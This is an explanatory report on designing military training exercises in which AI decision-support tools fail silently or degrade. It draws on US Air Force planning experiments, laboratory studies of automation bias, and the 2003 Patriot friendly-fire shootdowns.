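# Designing military training simulations that include system failures and degraded AI performance

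## What it means to train commanders with AI that fails

Military headquarters rehearse for war in exercises, in which a commander and staff work through an invented campaign while the organisers play the enemy and the neighbouring units. A growing number of headquarters now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools in this work to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. These tools are decision support systems, which give a commander or staff information, assessments or recommended actions but leave the decision to them. They can be wrong, out of date, cut off from their data or deceived by an enemy. In training with failing AI, the organisers deliberately cause such faults so that commanders practise noticing them, questioning the output and carrying on with the mission.

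Suppose that on the second day of an exercise, an air operations staff finds an enemy missile launcher that will move within the hour and asks its planning tool for ways to destroy it. Eight seconds later the tool lists ten plans. The first pairs an available aircraft with an infrared-guided weapon and gives the flying time and fuel, with no warning. But twenty minutes earlier the staff's own weather officer reported thick cloud over the launcher, which will blind the weapon's sensor. The exercise organisers, in another room, chose both the plan and the weather. Without intervening, they watch whether anyone opens the weather report, how long that takes, who speaks up, and whether the staff then discards only that plan or stops using the tool.

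The scene is invented, but AI tools made the same kind of error in a US Air Force experiment in the summer of 2025. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the experiment, later told reporters that the tools had proposed plans that would not work. His example was an infrared weapon matched to a target without allowing for cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

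### The tools in use in late 2026

Palantir's Maven Smart System, built for the Pentagon, combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track the results. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. According to a Pentagon official, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which took place between those months. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, in October, and that Marines already use a Maven application to file situation reports they used to file by hand. *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) also lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the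 system's uses. This wider use matters to exercise designers because a fault can now appear in a supply estimate or a routine report as easily as in a list of targets.

The US Army is building its own system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to replace separate programs for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data and AI applications. In trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). In July 2026, the division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized" (*Army leaders*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service). By September, NGC2 was reaching its first unit under a new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III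 Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The pace of the rollout now depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that its first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that its agents are meant to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action (outline plans). The launch release, quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It is unclear how many staffs use it yet. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in August, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing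 Down an Old System*, that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

GenAI.mil is more ordinary and far more widely used. It offers military versions of commercial chat assistants (Google's Gemini, and since August 2026 ChatGPT and Grok) for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reported a total of 1.7 million users by the end of August, and Graham (2026) later reported more than 2 million in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A planning annex that a staff officer drafts with it may reach the commander with no sign that AI wrote part of it.

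Other militaries are adopting similar tools. *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (Delaporte, 2026) reports that NATO has adopted Maven, France is developing its own system, Artemis.IA, and Ukraine's Delta system identifies and classifies thousands of Russian targets a week despite jamming. Exercises already include such tools. At African Lion 2026, which US forces ran in Morocco with some 30 partner nations, an American officer told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026) that an operations centre had used Maven to reach a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. That figure measures speed, but an assessor would also want to know how closely the staff checked the target in that time.

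### What the planning sprints at Nellis found

The best-known comparison of machine and human planners comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025 at its battle laboratory at Nellis, near Las Vegas. The general's remark about cloud concerned the second sprint, in which the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and the human crews produced three in sixteen minutes. The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this ratio and also that some of the plans would have failed.

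In the third sprint, six companies and one Air Force team brought tools for drafting courses of action, and military operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kind of problem. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, reports that the best tool's plans were 97 percent "viable" and tactically valid, against 48 percent for plans that people made, a result commentators have quoted since. The machines took less than a minute, compared with about nineteen minutes for the people. Viable here means roughly that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available, according to an essay on headquarters staffs in War on the Rocks, a US defence journal.

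The colonel who led the work gave most of the necessary caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 percent figure comes from one company's tool. Before the trial, that company had put all the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process. The human planners got the same material as about twenty pages of reading, then had one hour, under deliberate pressure, to solve problems outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the real networks and performance data. The colonel said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting a course of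 action is one of thirteen steps toward an executable plan.

Henley also reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, as notices that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The tools had failed to allow for weather in the previous sprint. Because people supplied the effects of weather in this event, the 97 percent score does not show whether the software would now allow for cloud.

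The two percentages therefore compare people with a machine, but only the machine had its problem prepared for it. The participants were battle-management operators, several of them junior, so applying the findings to commanders would need more evidence. The change in the operators' attitudes is more useful to a trainer than either figure. A first lieutenant who arrived sceptical told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust in the system. During her trial, the organisers were monitoring the outputs and saw no hallucinations (plausible output with no basis in fact). Her view may well have been right for that tool on that data, but the sprint gave her no practice with the same tool on bad data.

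### Kinds of exercise, and how a failure gets into one

Armed forces classify simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment in the field. In a virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment, such as a cockpit trainer or a mock control station. In a constructive simulation, real people give orders that computer-simulated troops, ships and aircraft carry out. Large exercises often combine all three.

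In a command-post exercise, a headquarters works at its own desks with its own software and communications, while a constructive simulation usually represents the forces below it. This format suits the training in this report well because the commander and staff are the trainees, and they use the AI tool in the same setting as they would in war. A wargame is looser. Players make decisions for opposing sides, and rules or umpires determine what follows. It needs little equipment, since an umpire can simply hand a player a printed recommendation that is wrong. Live exercises show the consequences best, but a false target may send real vehicles out on the road, and safety limits what the organisers can try.

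An inject is any event that the organisers introduce into an exercise, such as a refugee column, a lost radio link or, here, a fault in an AI tool. Exercise control, also known as the white cell, is the team that runs the exercise, releases the injects and knows the true situation. If the team cannot simulate an event, or doesn't want the expense, it can issue a white card, a notice to a unit that the event has occurred. The closed airfields at Nellis were white cards.

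White cards are cheap, and for some purposes they are enough. A card that reads "your targeting tool is down for two hours" tests whether a staff can plan without the tool, but not whether they would have noticed the fault without being told. Many faults in AI tools come without warning. In a silent failure, the output is wrong or missing and nothing alerts the user, as with the infrared weapon on the launcher. Degraded performance is less clear-cut, because the system still works, but less accurately, more slowly or on poorer data than usual. To rehearse either, the organisers need a tool whose errors they control. They can tamper with the real tool's inputs or build a surrogate model, a simplified stand-in for the real system.

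After the exercise, the staff takes part in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened, why, and what to change. In this kind of training, the review is also when they learn which of the AI's answers were false.

### Names for misplaced reliance

Psychologists who study automation have terms for what can go wrong between people and machines, most of them from work on pilots and control rooms. The terms overlap in everyday use, and an assessor who treats them as interchangeable will record different problems under one heading.

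Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without giving other evidence its due weight. For example, when a tool labels a field as an artillery position, an intelligence officer might pass on the label even though she has a fresh drone picture showing that the field is empty.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, a watch officer on a frigate might compare the software's air picture with the raw radar every ten minutes on the first day but stop by the fourth, although one missed aircraft could lead to the loss of the ship. He has been complacent even if the software happens to be right all week, so complacency can't be measured by counting bad outcomes alone.

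Relying on a faulty system can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a sensor feed dies, no alert appears, and the staff overlooks a river crossing that a patrol had reported by radio. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from the system, as when the air staff sends an infrared weapon into cloud. An exercise that plants only bad recommendations will not reveal omission errors, so exercise control also has to make the tool leave something out.

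The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. An assessor cannot judge this from one decision, because a commander who rejects the plan for the launcher may have spotted the cloud or may reject everything that comes from a computer. The exercise has to include both sound and faulty plans, and the assessor has to score the commander's decisions on both.

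Training can also cause overcorrection, in which people reject or recheck sound output because training has made the system seem less reliable than it is. A staff that met five planted errors in a morning might spend the next week verifying correct fuel figures by hand. People can refuse a tool for other reasons as well. According to The War Zone, in tests some years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant in his fighter because he was convinced it would endanger him.

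### Behaviour that an observer can record

People who call for this training usually say it should build critical thinking or resilience, but an observer can see only the sequence of actions a commander takes, as the missile launcher example shows.

| Behaviour | What the observer records in the launcher exercise |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone says or writes that the plan and the weather report disagree, and how many minutes after the plan appeared |
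| Diagnosing | The staff asks whether the tool ever received the weather report, and looks for the same fault in the other nine plans |
| Deciding how far to rely on the tool | The commander or chief of staff states which outputs the staff may still use and which need a second source |
| Continuing the mission | The staff picks another weapon, or plans by hand, before the launcher moves |
| Resuming use | Once exercise control restores the weather feed, the staff tests a few outputs against known facts and goes back to the tool |

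A staff can make this kind of diagnosis without an engineer if it knows enough to judge how far the fault extends. If the tool never received the weather, every plan that depends on visibility is suspect, but the tool's road distances are probably fine. If the staff only swaps the weapon, it saves this mission, but the fault will still be there for the next one.

The commander's own part in the sequence is to decide how much to rely on the tool, and there are usually options between full use and switching it off. A commander might keep using the software for routes and fuel but have people choose the weapons until the feed recovers. An observer should write down the reason as well as the decision, because a staff can reach the right plan by luck, for instance because the infrared weapon was out of stock. Without the reason, the record would suggest that the staff had noticed the failure.

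The table includes a mission row because a staff can do everything else well and still fail the mission. If it spends fifty minutes investigating the software thoroughly, the launcher gets away. A staff that never goes back to a tool that has recovered loses the speed its headquarters acquired the software to provide. Whether any of this behaviour continues outside the exercise is a question of transfer, which means applying what people learned in training to situations they did not practise.

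### Who asks for such training

Official rules cover related matters but don't directly address training with AI that fails. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, covers weapons with autonomous functions and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training that teaches them what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Most of the tools above are planning software rather than weapons, so the directive applies to them only indirectly. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to military AI in general. It puts into practice a set of ethical principles, one of which is that the people concerned should understand AI systems and their outputs. Making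 a tool fail in an exercise is one way to meet such requirements, though a lecture is another and much cheaper way.

The explicit calls for this training come from people writing about the armed forces, who have different worries. Delaporte wants forces to learn both to exploit AI and to work without it, much as armies kept teaching map and compass after satellite navigation arrived. She proposes exercises in degraded conditions and "AI literacy" at every level of command. The War on the Rocks essay describes two dangers for a headquarters that shrinks its staff because machines do the work. The first is that officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and cannot easily check, which an enemy could exploit by feeding decoys and false signals to the sensors without touching the software. The second is that a staff that loses the habit of planning unaided may be unable to plan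 when the network fails or the data is bad.

These dangers need different exercises. Commanders can practice planning without the tool if a white card declares it unavailable. To practice checking polished output, they need a tool that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

*AI in Military Education*, by the military educators Augier and Porchia, raises a problem that comes earlier in a career. It borrows from medicine the distinction between deskilling, which is losing a skill, and never-skilling, which is failing to acquire it. When the software fails, a captain who has always had it may lack the experience of planning by hand that a colonel built up over fifteen years. For that captain, an exercise with a failing tool could be a first attempt at the work rather than a refresher. The medical findings concern clinicians, and applying them to officers is so far an argument by analogy.

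Kane and Chaudhry want training to guard against both trusting AI too much and trusting it too little. They expect articulate recommendations with precise coordinates to invite too much deference. They also warn that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and bypass it in the field. They argue that the Pentagon makes such training harder by requiring new models to enter service within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out how a model fails and even less to build an exercise around it.

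In June 2026, US Army instructors trained twelve soldiers of a support group in Puerto Rico on Maven before a deployment, according to DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). In the standard curriculum, commanders and other senior leaders get a two-hour overview, operators take a six-hour course, and soldiers who build applications take a forty-hour course. The operators learned to make maps and layer data on them, and the builders learned to turn raw data into applications.

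## What experiments show about practising with failing automation

The Army could add a slide to its Maven course warning that the software is sometimes wrong, at almost no cost. Making the software fail in an exercise requires a tool with controllable errors, a script and people to run both. The extra expense is justified only if experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than hearing about one does. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this directly with engineering students and a simulated spacecraft.

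### The Berlin life-support simulation

In the simulation, five subsystems keep the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable by holding oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set limits. They run on their own until a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. One person supervises them with the help of an automated aid, which raises an alarm when it detects a fault and then displays a diagnosis with a list of steps for dealing with it.

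When the alarm goes off, the operator clicks to acknowledge it and can then compare the diagnosis with the raw readings before ordering a repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the faulty subsystem by hand. If the diagnosis was right, the fault clears, and the operator confirms that the readings are back in range and switches the alarm off. If it was wrong, the fault remains and the operator has to find the real cause without help.

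The tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds. This lets the researchers log every check each person makes. Two side tasks compete for the operator's attention: writing down a gas reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

Military decision support has two similar parts, and either can fail. Software that flags a moving missile launcher is like the alarm, and software that proposes a weapon to use against it is like the diagnosis.

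### Warning people, or letting them miss a fault

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students who had never used the simulation, and later excluded one who ignored the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the diagnostic aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

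The students then practised for three 20-minute runs, with ten faults in total. For half the students, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two faults but correctly diagnosed the other eight. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and after each run the experimenter told them how well they had done. This feedback mattered because a student who overlooked a fault the aid had missed, and was never told about it, would think the aid had worked.

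The test followed in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and included fourteen faults. The aid dealt correctly with eleven of them, including the first nine. It gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers counted an omission error if a student had not reacted to an unreported fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range. They counted a commission error if a student ordered the wrong repair on the aid's advice.

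| Behaviour in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had also met two unreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% across both groups | about 74% across both groups |

At the first unreported fault, the percentages are consistent with eight out of ten people in one group and two out of eleven in the other. The difference is large, but the experiment was very small, so a designer should not expect the same figures elsewhere. The result is more believable because the log contains a likely reason for it. The students who had met failures opened about a third more readings while everything seemed normal, even before the aid first failed in the test.

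By the second unreported fault, the warned students had almost caught up with those who had experienced failures in practice, where a missed fault did no harm. Experiencing a failure during the test had improved the warned students' performance in a way that the warning had not. For a headquarters, the first missed fault might mean missing an enemy river crossing, so having that first experience in an exercise could be quite valuable even if the advantage lasts for only one event.

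The false diagnosis at the end misled both groups equally. Students who had learned that the aid could overlook a fault watched more closely for faults but treated its diagnoses as before. Students in both groups opened an average of 60 percent of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, those who later detected the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who were misled. How closely a student watched for unreported faults did not predict whether that student would detect a false diagnosis.

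### The benefit applies to the fault that people practised

The same laboratory had already run the reverse experiment, also with 24 people. In training, the aid detected every fault but sometimes gave a false diagnosis. According to Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced this later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur. But when the aid showed no fault, they looked at the readings no more often than the others. In both experiments, people checked more thoroughly only for the kind of failure they had practised with, whether false diagnoses or missing alarms.

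Both experiments tested people straight after training, but a later one waited a week. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system with automatic fault repair. The automation was fully reliable for some of them, misdiagnosed faults for others and missed faults for the rest. A week later, they worked with it for three hours and met both kinds of failure. Those who had practised with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system misdiagnosed one, the same gap that appeared in Berlin. The training also left the groups with different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test. A good or bad opinion of a tool may therefore not last long once people are using it again.

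The gap is a problem because the unpractised failure can be the more harmful one. Across the 45 people, misdiagnosed faults led to many more errors than missed faults. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared wrong advice with missing advice at the first failure after a run of correct operation, and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When an alert is missing, people have to find the problem with whatever attention they can spare, but wrong advice gives them an answer, so a busy person may stop looking.

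Exercise designers should therefore list what the tool does and make each important function fail at least once. A staff that practises only with bad weapon recommendations may become good at checking weapons against the weather but never check whether the tool failed to flag a second launcher.

Bahner and colleagues also see a benefit in distrust that stays limited to the function that failed. People can go on using the other functions, which is close to what calibrated reliance requires. Earlier work by Muir and Moray had suggested that distrust instead spreads from one function of a system to the rest. If the Berlin result holds for staffs, an exercise with failing target alerts need not make officers suspicious of the same tool's fuel calculations. But each group in the Berlin study had only about a dozen students, so a modest spread of distrust between functions could easily have gone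 unnoticed.

### People can check the evidence and still miss the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that training people to look at the raw data is often not enough to prevent the false diagnosis. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students used versions of the aid that automated different amounts of the work, and another 14 did everything by hand. While the aid worked, it raised correct diagnoses to about 100 percent, from between 81 and 86 percent when the same students had worked without it.

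Then the aid gave its first false diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the problem was well within the students' ability. The log showed that 11 of the 18 accepted the false diagnosis even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The time students spent on each reading suggests why. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't match the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. The researchers compare this to looking without seeing, where people keep going through the checks after they have stopped paying attention to the results.

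The researchers tested the idea in a second experiment with 88 students. At the end of the session, they stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, then asked what the student had checked and what the readings had been. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice. Six had skipped at least one necessary reading, and the other five had opened them all. Of those five, only one could report the contradictory data correctly. Three said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis would have led them to expect, when it had been much too low. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all of the readings they had checked.

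An officer in the launcher exercise could make the same mistake by opening the weather report, glancing at it and approving the infrared weapon. A log of opened files would show that the officer had checked the report, so to detect the mistake an observer would have to hear what the officer thought the report contained.

The second experiment also varied whether students had met a failure before, by giving half of them a false diagnosis at the very start of the session. Within each half, some then received five correct diagnoses before the critical false one, and others received twenty. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that everyone had passed a test of manual fault-finding before being accepted and had heard a warning that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it.

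Nine of the 44 students who had experienced no earlier failure followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only seven people. The number of correct diagnoses in between had no clear effect, although the researchers had expected a long run of good advice to make people less careful.

In the longer session, students who had met an early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others, and this difference lasted for the whole session. Their reported trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking the aid just as carefully as their trust returned. This is encouraging for trainers, because officers who leave an exercise convinced that a tool is useless may not use it at all. The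 extra checking did not take measurably more time, though a check that takes one click in this simulation may take a phone call in a headquarters.

The early failure came after training, at the beginning of the test session, when the students were already doing the real task. The experiment therefore shows only that one failure protects people against a similar failure later in the same session, at most about two hours afterwards. Manzey and colleagues propose only that training programmes should take such experience into account. They also point out that trust and carelessness normally develop over months and years, which a laboratory has to compress into a few hours.

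Nor did the researchers count how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Without that count, the experiment cannot rule out overcorrection.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a well-known review, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. A designer who proposes an exercise with failing AI will probably meet objections based on these conclusions, which, taken at face value, would make the exercise a waste of time.

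The Berlin experiments support the point about instructions. Every student had heard a warning, but most of those who had only the warning missed the first unreported fault. The review does not support replacing the exercise with a slide.

The experiments support the review's claim that training cannot prevent the bias if "prevent" means eliminate, but count against it if "prevent" means reduce. Two of the eleven or so students who had practised with unreported faults still missed one, and two of the 44 who had met a false diagnosis still followed the next. Training can be worth paying for without being perfect. Armed forces teach people to shoot although some of them will miss, and a fall from nine errors to two would be a good result for a morning's work.

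Manzey, who co-wrote the review, seems to favour the milder reading of the evidence. He was first author of a 2012 paper suggesting that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure". The two statements are compatible if training reduces the number of errors without removing the tendency behind them. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as training. Ordinary practice with a working tool gives people many reasons to trust it without checking. Exercises with planted failures differ in this respect, so the review's statement about "simple practice" may not apply to them.

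The review's conclusion about experts deserves more attention than its conclusion about training, because it gives designers no reason to excuse senior officers for their long experience. The review also reports that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so a full operations room does not guarantee that someone will speak up. Studies of airline pilots, who train for failures throughout their careers, also address whether experience protects people, and are more useful for deciding how often to include a failure in an exercise.

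### Soldiers who trust the software too little

The Berlin researchers were looking for too much trust in automation, but some of the evidence from military personnel shows too little. An exercise full of failing software could deepen distrust among people who already reject sound advice.

"Black Box Warfare" (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a decision support system that the military uses for targeting. Its two experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a recommendation because it comes from software. The aversion was strongest when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. It decreased when the interface included an explanation, which also led people to evaluate the recommendation more thoughtfully. The experiments varied the stakes and the information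 on the screen, so they offer no evidence about training. They do show that designers cannot assume whether soldiers will trust a system too much or too little.

Experience with AI may partly determine whether people trust it too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment within a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment could detect both too much trust, when someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and too little, when someone kept a wrong answer despite right advice.

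Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

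If the same curve applied to officers, a short introduction such as the two-hour Maven overview for senior leaders could make a wary colonel overconfident. That is speculation, because the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course. It also measured general experience with AI, not whether people had seen a particular tool fail. Still, the possibility is a reason to include a failure in the first hours of instruction rather than save it for an advanced course that commanders never attend.

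The closest evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military education and the academy's teaching about AI may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it.

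The cadets may have done better for other reasons. They had chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also answered in May 2025, nearly two years after Horowitz and Kahn first published the public's results. Many more people had become familiar with AI by then, so a civilian sample from 2025 might have done better too. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets are years away from commanding a headquarters.

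In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues also cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people make more automation-bias errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. This fits the Berlin results. As a tool improves, its users have fewer chances to learn in ordinary work that it can be wrong. An exercise can provide those chances if the trainees were already inclined to trust the tool.

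The Israeli and German findings may conflict less than they seem to. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to doing several tasks at once, and the Berlin students had to watch five subsystems and do two other jobs for up to two hours. A respondent considering one strike with civilians nearby is in a different position. The same officer might well refuse a recommended strike on a crowded street and later approve forty supply estimates without opening any of them. Exercise designers should therefore look for both kinds of error and expect them in different parts of the headquarters' work.

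### How far students can stand for commanders

The Berlin percentages cannot be used to forecast how a division staff would perform. In all but one experiment, the students took the test within hours of their training, sometimes within minutes. The exception waited a week, which provides little evidence about an officer who attends an exercise in March and deploys in October. The general pattern may carry over: warnings alone do little, people learn about the failure they have experienced, and opening the right document does not prove that someone understood it. Even that is an inference from a simulated control room to a very different workplace.

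The students in the experiments could do the job without the aid. They had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and the 88 in the later experiment had to pass a test first, so they knew what to do when they became suspicious. An officer who never learned to plan by hand may sense that something is wrong but have no way to find out what, so practising with a failing tool might only make that officer anxious. It would make sense to teach the manual method before introducing failures.

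Errors were also unusually easy to confirm. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to prove the aid right or wrong, and in the 2012 experiments the readings clearly contradicted the false diagnosis. Military data is seldom this conclusive. If a drone picture shows an empty field, the artillery may never have been there, or it may have left ten minutes ago.

Language models add a further difficulty. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false output that nothing marks as a failure. The Berlin aid's alarm and diagnosis were easy to tell apart, but a chat assistant summarises reports, calculates fuel and drafts orders in the same window and the same confident prose. An officer who catches an invented source in a summary might become more careful with all of the assistant's output, or only with its sources. The Berlin results suggest the officer would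 be more careful only with sources, but the Berlin aid was much simpler, so designers should test this on the actual tool before relying on it.

A commander's task also differs from the students'. Each student sat alone at a screen and could open any reading with a click. A commander usually hears a recommendation from an officer who has already accepted it, perhaps after others have summarised it on a slide. The commander can check it by asking where the target's position came from or what would show that it was wrong, but has to do so in front of a staff that wants to get on with the plan. Finding out whether encountering a failure makes commanders more likely to ask will require running the experiment with a commander and staff together.

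## Choosing which failures to practise

Practice seems to protect people mainly when the same function fails again, so the choice of injects largely determines what a staff will learn. An exercise of a few days has room for only a handful. Accident reports are a good source because investigators have already worked out what the equipment displayed, what other evidence existed and why nobody used it in time.

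A designer can build an exercise from those findings. Exercise control introduces the misleading display as the fault. The evidence that contradicted it serves as the cue, so trainees must be able to reach it. The exercise then teaches whatever action would have prevented the accident. The designer should usually change the details, because officers who recognise a famous case will already know the answer.

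### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose radar and software track objects in the sky, label them and guide missiles to the hostile ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

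A Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when it saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards it. The crew queried the object with its IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no answer, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

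The software had based the label on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the specific threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. They had checked that the switches were in the right position, but some power failures produced no cockpit warning. Both crews were therefore relying on equipment that had failed without warning them.

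The Patriot crew could have checked very little in that minute. It had no codes loaded for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and it had no wide picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought such a picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also thought the software would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was changing, but waiting would have been hard for people who believed a missile was heading for them.

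The inquiry describes the crew as fully trained. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and focused their training on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures and rules of engagement. An assessor who scored the crew against those procedures would have given it full marks. Exercise designers should therefore have assessors judge decisions against the true situation as well as the procedures.

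Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement between posts adds little confirmation if they use the same kind of software or pass each other the same track, because one error can then appear on every screen. A headquarters with several AI tools that draw on one database has the same problem.

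Patriot displays sometimes showed false missiles. Some were friendly aircraft and others corresponded to nothing in the sky, according to Riggs, a witness quoted in a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database. Riggs was in a command post where everyone was staring at the screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The system sometimes corrected itself, but not always.

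Trusting the label was especially risky because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose, to use an invented error rate, that the software recognised every real missile and mislabelled only one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile. It would then show about 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so a missile symbol would be right about one time in five. If missiles and friendly aircraft came in equal numbers, the symbol would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The same effect applies to any tool that searches for something rare. A designer who fills an exercise with genuine targets will therefore make the tool look more trustworthy than it would be in a war where they are scarce.

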